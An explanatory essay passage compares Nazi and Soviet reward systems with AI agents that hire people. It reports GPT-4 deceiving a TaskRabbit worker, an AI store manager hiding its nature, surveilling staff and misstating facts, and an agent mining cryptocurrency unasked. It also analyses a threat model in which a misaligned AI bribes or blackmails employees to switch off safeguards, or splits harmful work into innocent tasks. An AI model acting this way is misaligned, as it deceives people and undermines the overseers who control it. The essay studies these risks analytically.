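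Eichmann's conduct during the war also counts against pure careerism. His last promotion came in November 1941, before most of the deportations he organised, and his zeal did not fade without another, though he may still have been hoping for one. But in late 1944, when Himmler wanted to halt the killing, Eichmann was still trying to have Jews driven out of Budapest on foot. A man who cared only about his career would have followed his superior's change of mind. Arendt knew about this and attributed it to Eichmann's loyalty to Hitler's will, which he treated as law. That kind of loyalty, however, is itself a conviction and differs from a concern for one's own advancement.

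Arendt therefore probably underestimated how much Eichmann believed, although she was right that he cared a great deal about his career. Cesarani's account has the advantage of allowing for both ambition and belief. If he is right, ambition came first and led Eichmann into an institution where he learned to believe, much as the ambitious clerk in the earlier example came to share his new colleagues' views.

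### Ambition among believers

Ambition and belief can sometimes be distinguished at a particular moment in one man's life. Klingelhöfer belonged to an antisemitic group in 1920, too early to have been seeking an SS career, and Eichmann persisted in 1944 against his superior's wishes. Neither fact shows how much each motive contributed to the murders committed between those dates. By the time of the murders, the SS was promoting men for acting on the beliefs it had selected them for, so ambition and belief nearly always encouraged the same conduct.

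Researchers have a better chance of separating ambition from belief when they compare groups, provided they can find something that affected ambition but not belief. Academy marks in Argentina come close to meeting this condition. Even there, the comparison shows only the additional effect of career pressure among officers who mostly shared the army's hatred of the left.

Two hypothetical SS officers each weigh the drawbacks of joining a killing unit at 10. Both have the same antisemitic convictions, which count for 6 in favour of joining. One has a stalled career, so the prospect of promotion adds 5 and he joins, with a total of 11. The other is doing well, so promotion adds only 1 and he does not join, with a total of 7. A researcher who compared them would find that their careers explained the whole difference and belief none of it. Yet the stalled officer would not have joined without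 his convictions, because the prospect of promotion counted for only 5.

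## AI systems that pay people

The SS and the NKVD could reward people because they controlled posts and salaries. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. It usually has only the money and authority that somebody gives it, but agents have begun to hire people. In a 2023 test, with some help from researchers, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Some businesses now let agents recruit staff without such help, though this is much less common than publicity has made it seem.

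### How an agent hires someone

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how hiring works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It then either messages one person or posts a task and picks from those who apply. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow and pays the worker once they upload proof, such as a photo with a time and place attached, and the agent accepts it.

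The jobs on RentAHuman are mostly small. One agent's listing was for bringing a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see how the site worked, mentions a request to find a tree that looked thirsty and water it. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described the site's tasks as usually brief. By early December, people as well as agents could post tasks, according to the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

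Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent can hire people through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, rather than a special marketplace, if its user supplies a login and card details.

### Many sign-ups and little work

RentAHuman had 590,000 registered workers in March, 776,000 by July and 787,000 profiles in December, so growth had almost stopped by the second half of the year. These numbers are weak evidence of how much work people got. Landes writes in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 people in its launch week, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco, but two days later nobody had done it.

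The German newspaper Die Zeit went further and reported that no jobs had gone through the site. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, which sells its own AI tools, recounts the investigation. A researcher, Christopher Helm, had found the site's internal data unprotected and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and none showed any bookings. Tani, however, told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March.

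Independent data from the same month support Helm. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Requesters had marked 37 of them as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The tasks offered 12,049 places in total, because a single request for social media followers might include 500 places. The study gives inconsistent figures for the share of places filled, but the highest is about 2.5 percent. Some of Tani's 5,500 jobs may have come later, or the site may have counted them in a way that the bookings column did not reflect. RentAHuman's home page gives no total that could resolve the discrepancy.

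WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried for two days to find work on RentAHuman. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts that he offered to work for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, but heard nothing back. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He finished without earning "a single cent", according to the headline of his Ars Technica account, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

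The flower delivery was an advertisement, and so was the site's best-known job, in which people stood in public with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Landes found that the sign job was a contest in which only three people got paid. Die Zeit tracked down three people who had said that a bot named Memeothy had hired them. All three had approached the bot themselves and made their deals in private messages on X, not through RentAHuman.

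It is often unclear whether an AI was hiring. Only 99 of the 303 tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar studied arrived through the channels meant for software, and people can use those channels too. One account, which at times called itself "Claude", posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for someone typing but possible with an ordinary script. Rogers concluded that the founders of AI startups were closely managing some of the supposedly independent agents.

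Some workers paid the site about $10 a month for verification to improve their chance of being hired, but none of the users whom Helm reached had ever received a job. On *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims revenue of $20,000 a month within two weeks of the launch. Fees from about 2,000 verified workers would account for all of that. If hardly any jobs were going through, workers may well have paid the site more in those weeks than they earned through it.

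The company has since taken on jobs that have more obvious customers and look more like normal business than the signs and the Pepsi did. It collects recordings of household chores for training robots, and has helped to run a laundromat with an AI manager. The only account of these jobs comes from the company itself.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, provides better evidence of an AI hiring people. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. RetailWire reports that its interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes and that it offered jobs to about half the applicants. It told them it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good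 applicants". Fortune (2026) reports that an agent at a café also run by Andon Labs advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

In August 2026 Luna dismissed someone for the first time, an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

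Luna, an AI store manager, was an undemanding boss. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". But Luna watched the staff through cameras. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this surveillance along with false statements about the shop.

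Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs Luna's staff, guarantees their pay and makes the final decision on dismissals. It also had to sign the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna therefore has a say over a few jobs only for as long as Andon Labs allows it.

### Could an AI favour its helpers for jobs?

Luna runs one shop, but screening software influences hiring at many companies. The law firm Hanson Bridgett summarises a study of more than four million job applications to 150 American employers, most of which relied on the same few vendors. The researchers calculated that about 40,000 more Black and Asian applicants would have advanced if the software had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. Although racial bias is a different problem from a system rewarding its helpers, the study suggests that a few systems can change the prospects of very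 many people, who may never learn why they were rejected.

Such a preference can arise without anyone designing it. JURIST reports that Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned from past hiring data to mark down applications containing the word "women's". Deliberately favouring helpers would be harder, because the system would have to recognise them among the applicants and keep favouring them from one vacancy to the next. The favour would also motivate people to help only if they expected it beforehand. Soviet officials who had never heard of the cash envelopes can't have taken their posts to get one.

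The value of such a favour would depend on how many employers use the same system. Suppose a tool shortlists 10 of 200 applicants, and a manager then picks one of the ten at random. The table shows an applicant's chance of at least one offer.

| | Applies to one employer | Applies to 20 employers with the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicant | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Applicant the tool always shortlists | 10% | 88% |
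| Applicant the tool always rejects | 0% | 0% |

A guaranteed place on one employer's shortlist still leaves a 90% chance of not getting the job, which is a poor reward for doing something risky. Guaranteed places on 20 employers' shortlists give an 88% chance of at least one job offer (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). The same tool can also shut someone out completely, so it would be at least as useful for threats as for rewards. Promotions are probably harder to rig than first jobs because managers usually know the candidates, though a system that assessed employees' work could still have some influence.

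A California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers and applicants about such tools in writing and barred them from relying on the tools alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Such a ban would also not cover a manager who chooses freely among ten names picked by a tool, even though the manager cannot tell who was left off the list.

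### The argument that an AI could buy help

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers an AI system that a leading AI company uses internally and that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users. The paper argues that such a system would probably try to manipulate employees, that it would probably succeed within a few years, and that the result could be catastrophic. The system might, for example, bribe employees with promises of future reward.

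Such a promise would have to be very large. Suppose an AI offers an employee $10 million, payable once it has the power to pay. The employee thinks it has a 5 percent chance of gaining that power and a 20 percent chance of then keeping its word. The offer is worth $10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = $100,000, which the employee must weigh against the loss of a career and perhaps a prison sentence. But a persuasive AI might raise both estimates without changing the actual odds, and it would need to convince only one person with the right access.

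Asking is also dangerous for the AI. If it approaches ten employees and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all ten keep quiet is under 3 percent. Hitler ran no such risk when he paid his generals, because they had no higher authority to report him to. An AI that chose its targets well would face better odds, but a single report could be enough to get it shut down.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes another objection, that an AI powerful enough to reward its helpers would no longer need them and would take what it wanted. The paper disputes this even for a system that is greedy, indifferent to people and far stronger than they are. If several such systems exist, each has a reason to hold back, because people can flee the one that robs them most. If people can't flee, they can still stop producing more than they need to live on. A farmer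 who grows 100 sacks and loses 80 every year will soon grow only 20, leaving no surplus to steal. A patient system would therefore do better to pay for the grain in advance.

This is a good reason to expect payment for work that continues year after year, but a much weaker one for an employee bribed to switch off a safeguard, because once he has done it he has nothing left to withhold. The paper also assumes that no outside authority can enforce promises between people and the system. An employee who understood this would want the money first, but then the AI would have to trust him. Hitler's payments did not secure the loyalty of Field Marshal Witzleben, who took them while agreeing to command the army in a coup.

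### What the regimes had that an AI lacks

The Nazi and Soviet leaders could tax, plunder and print money, but AI agents have so far been bad at making it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, and a year later Andon Market had not made one either. Almost all the money that agents spend therefore comes from people who could stop supplying it. A possible exception, cited by Krook, is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, although nothing in its task called for it. Agents may also not need much money. The median pay for the tasks in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, so Luna's starting budget could have paid 4,000 workers at that rate.

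It is harder for an AI to reward people with jobs than with cash. The Soviet party controlled important posts throughout the country, but an AI can hand out jobs only inside an organisation whose owners allow it. The owners can also reverse its decisions, as Andon Labs could have done with the dismissal.

The regimes also wrote the law. A Hamburg merchant who bought a Jewish firm at a fifth of its value became its legal owner, and nobody could challenge him in court while the regime lasted. An AI can't make a bribe legal, and even a worker who has done an honest job for one may struggle to enforce the deal, because an AI agent is not a legal person and the contract has to be with someone else. JURIST lists the developer, the account holder and the platform as possible parties. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested the process, one of them followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent in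 the proof, but was never paid.

People took the regimes' promises seriously partly because the regimes seemed likely to last. An AI system has no record of lasting, and the company that runs it may replace it within months. Luna could not keep track of its own attendance policy, so nobody should have relied on it to remember a favour. Newer systems will probably have better memories, but they may still break their promises.

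Lock-in is the condition that varies most when an AI is the one paying. Someone who has watered a tree for $25 loses nothing if the agent disappears the next day. But an employee who has taken a bribe can't admit it without ruining himself, just as Brauchitsch felt he had to deny his payments under oath. An AI with a record of the bribe could blackmail the employee, but carrying out the threat would reveal its own conduct, so he would have some hold over it too.

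All the regimes' rewards also depended on the recipients knowing, at least roughly, whom they had to please. Hitler's generals knew where the money came from, and Soviet officials knew the party could take away their flats. Workers on RentAHuman often can't tell whether they are working for a person or a machine. The site labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including every one that came through the software channels. People in this position may still do the job, but they can't feel loyal to an AI or afraid of losing its favour.

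### Paying for harmless-looking pieces

An AI with a harmful goal might not need anyone's loyalty. It could divide the work into small, innocent-looking jobs and pay a different person to do each one. JURIST gives the example of a stalker who asks an AI agent to learn someone's daily routine. One worker notes when a person leaves a building, and another photographs a different address in the afternoon. Neither worker knows about the other, and only the agent and the stalker see the whole pattern.

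The participation condition (B + R + P ≥ C) shows why hiring people this way could be cheap. The regimes got people to do terrible things by adding to the left-hand side, with doctrine, rewards and threats. Splitting up a task instead removes nearly all of C, because a worker who sees nothing wrong has no bad conscience and expects no punishment. A payment of $25 may then be enough, even with belief and fear both at zero. The closest parallel in the history of the two regimes is the Hamburg removal men and locksmiths, who did their usual work for their usual pay, rather than the bounty hunters. Most of the Hamburg workers could guess where the crates came from, however, whereas an AI's workers might see no sign of what their work was for.

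This method has limits. Some harmful acts can't be cut into innocent pieces, because somebody has to do the part that is plainly wrong. Workers make mistakes or get suspicious, and on RentAHuman most of the places stayed empty. People can also split up tasks without an AI. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating fake accounts. But an agent has the advantage of being able to organise hundreds of small jobs at once.

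Abusive tasks appeared on RentAHuman in its first three weeks, including requests to open email accounts in bulk and to impersonate somebody in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and judged only one of the 52 to be harmless. Their breakdown by type of abuse adds up to only 35, so the true share of abusive tasks is somewhere between a ninth and a sixth. They attribute some of these tasks to human operators and could not rule out a person behind any of the others.

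### Identity checks, platform duties and liability

Tracing payments is the easiest way to find out who is behind an agent. The JURIST commentator found that RentAHuman settled its payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, so in principle each payment leads back to a person or a company, unlike some cryptocurrency payments. But such checks also keep out honest people. The commentator learned during registration that the site's tasks were not available in Iran. RentAHuman's own verification is aimed at the workers, although the people who hire them most need checking.

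Platforms could do more with the information they already have. Mehta and Deshkumar want them to disclose whether an agent posted a task, warn workers about risky kinds of job, and stop requesters from closing a task after the work is done without paying for it or formally rejecting it. The screening rules would have caught crude abuse with almost no effect on honest users. None of these measures would reliably expose a harmful task that had been split up well, because each piece looks harmless. To detect one, a platform would have to compare all the tasks from one paying customer, so it would again need to know who that customer is.

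Criminal law already covers a person who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime is an "innocent agent", and the person who set up the crime takes the blame. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the husband.

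The rule fails when nobody intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user and the developer didn't intend this, the workers may not have known, and the law can't punish software. Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and developers liable for harm to the public. Strict liability seems fairer for users than for workers, because a user can limit the agent's budget and read its messages, while a worker may have seen only a request to photograph a building.
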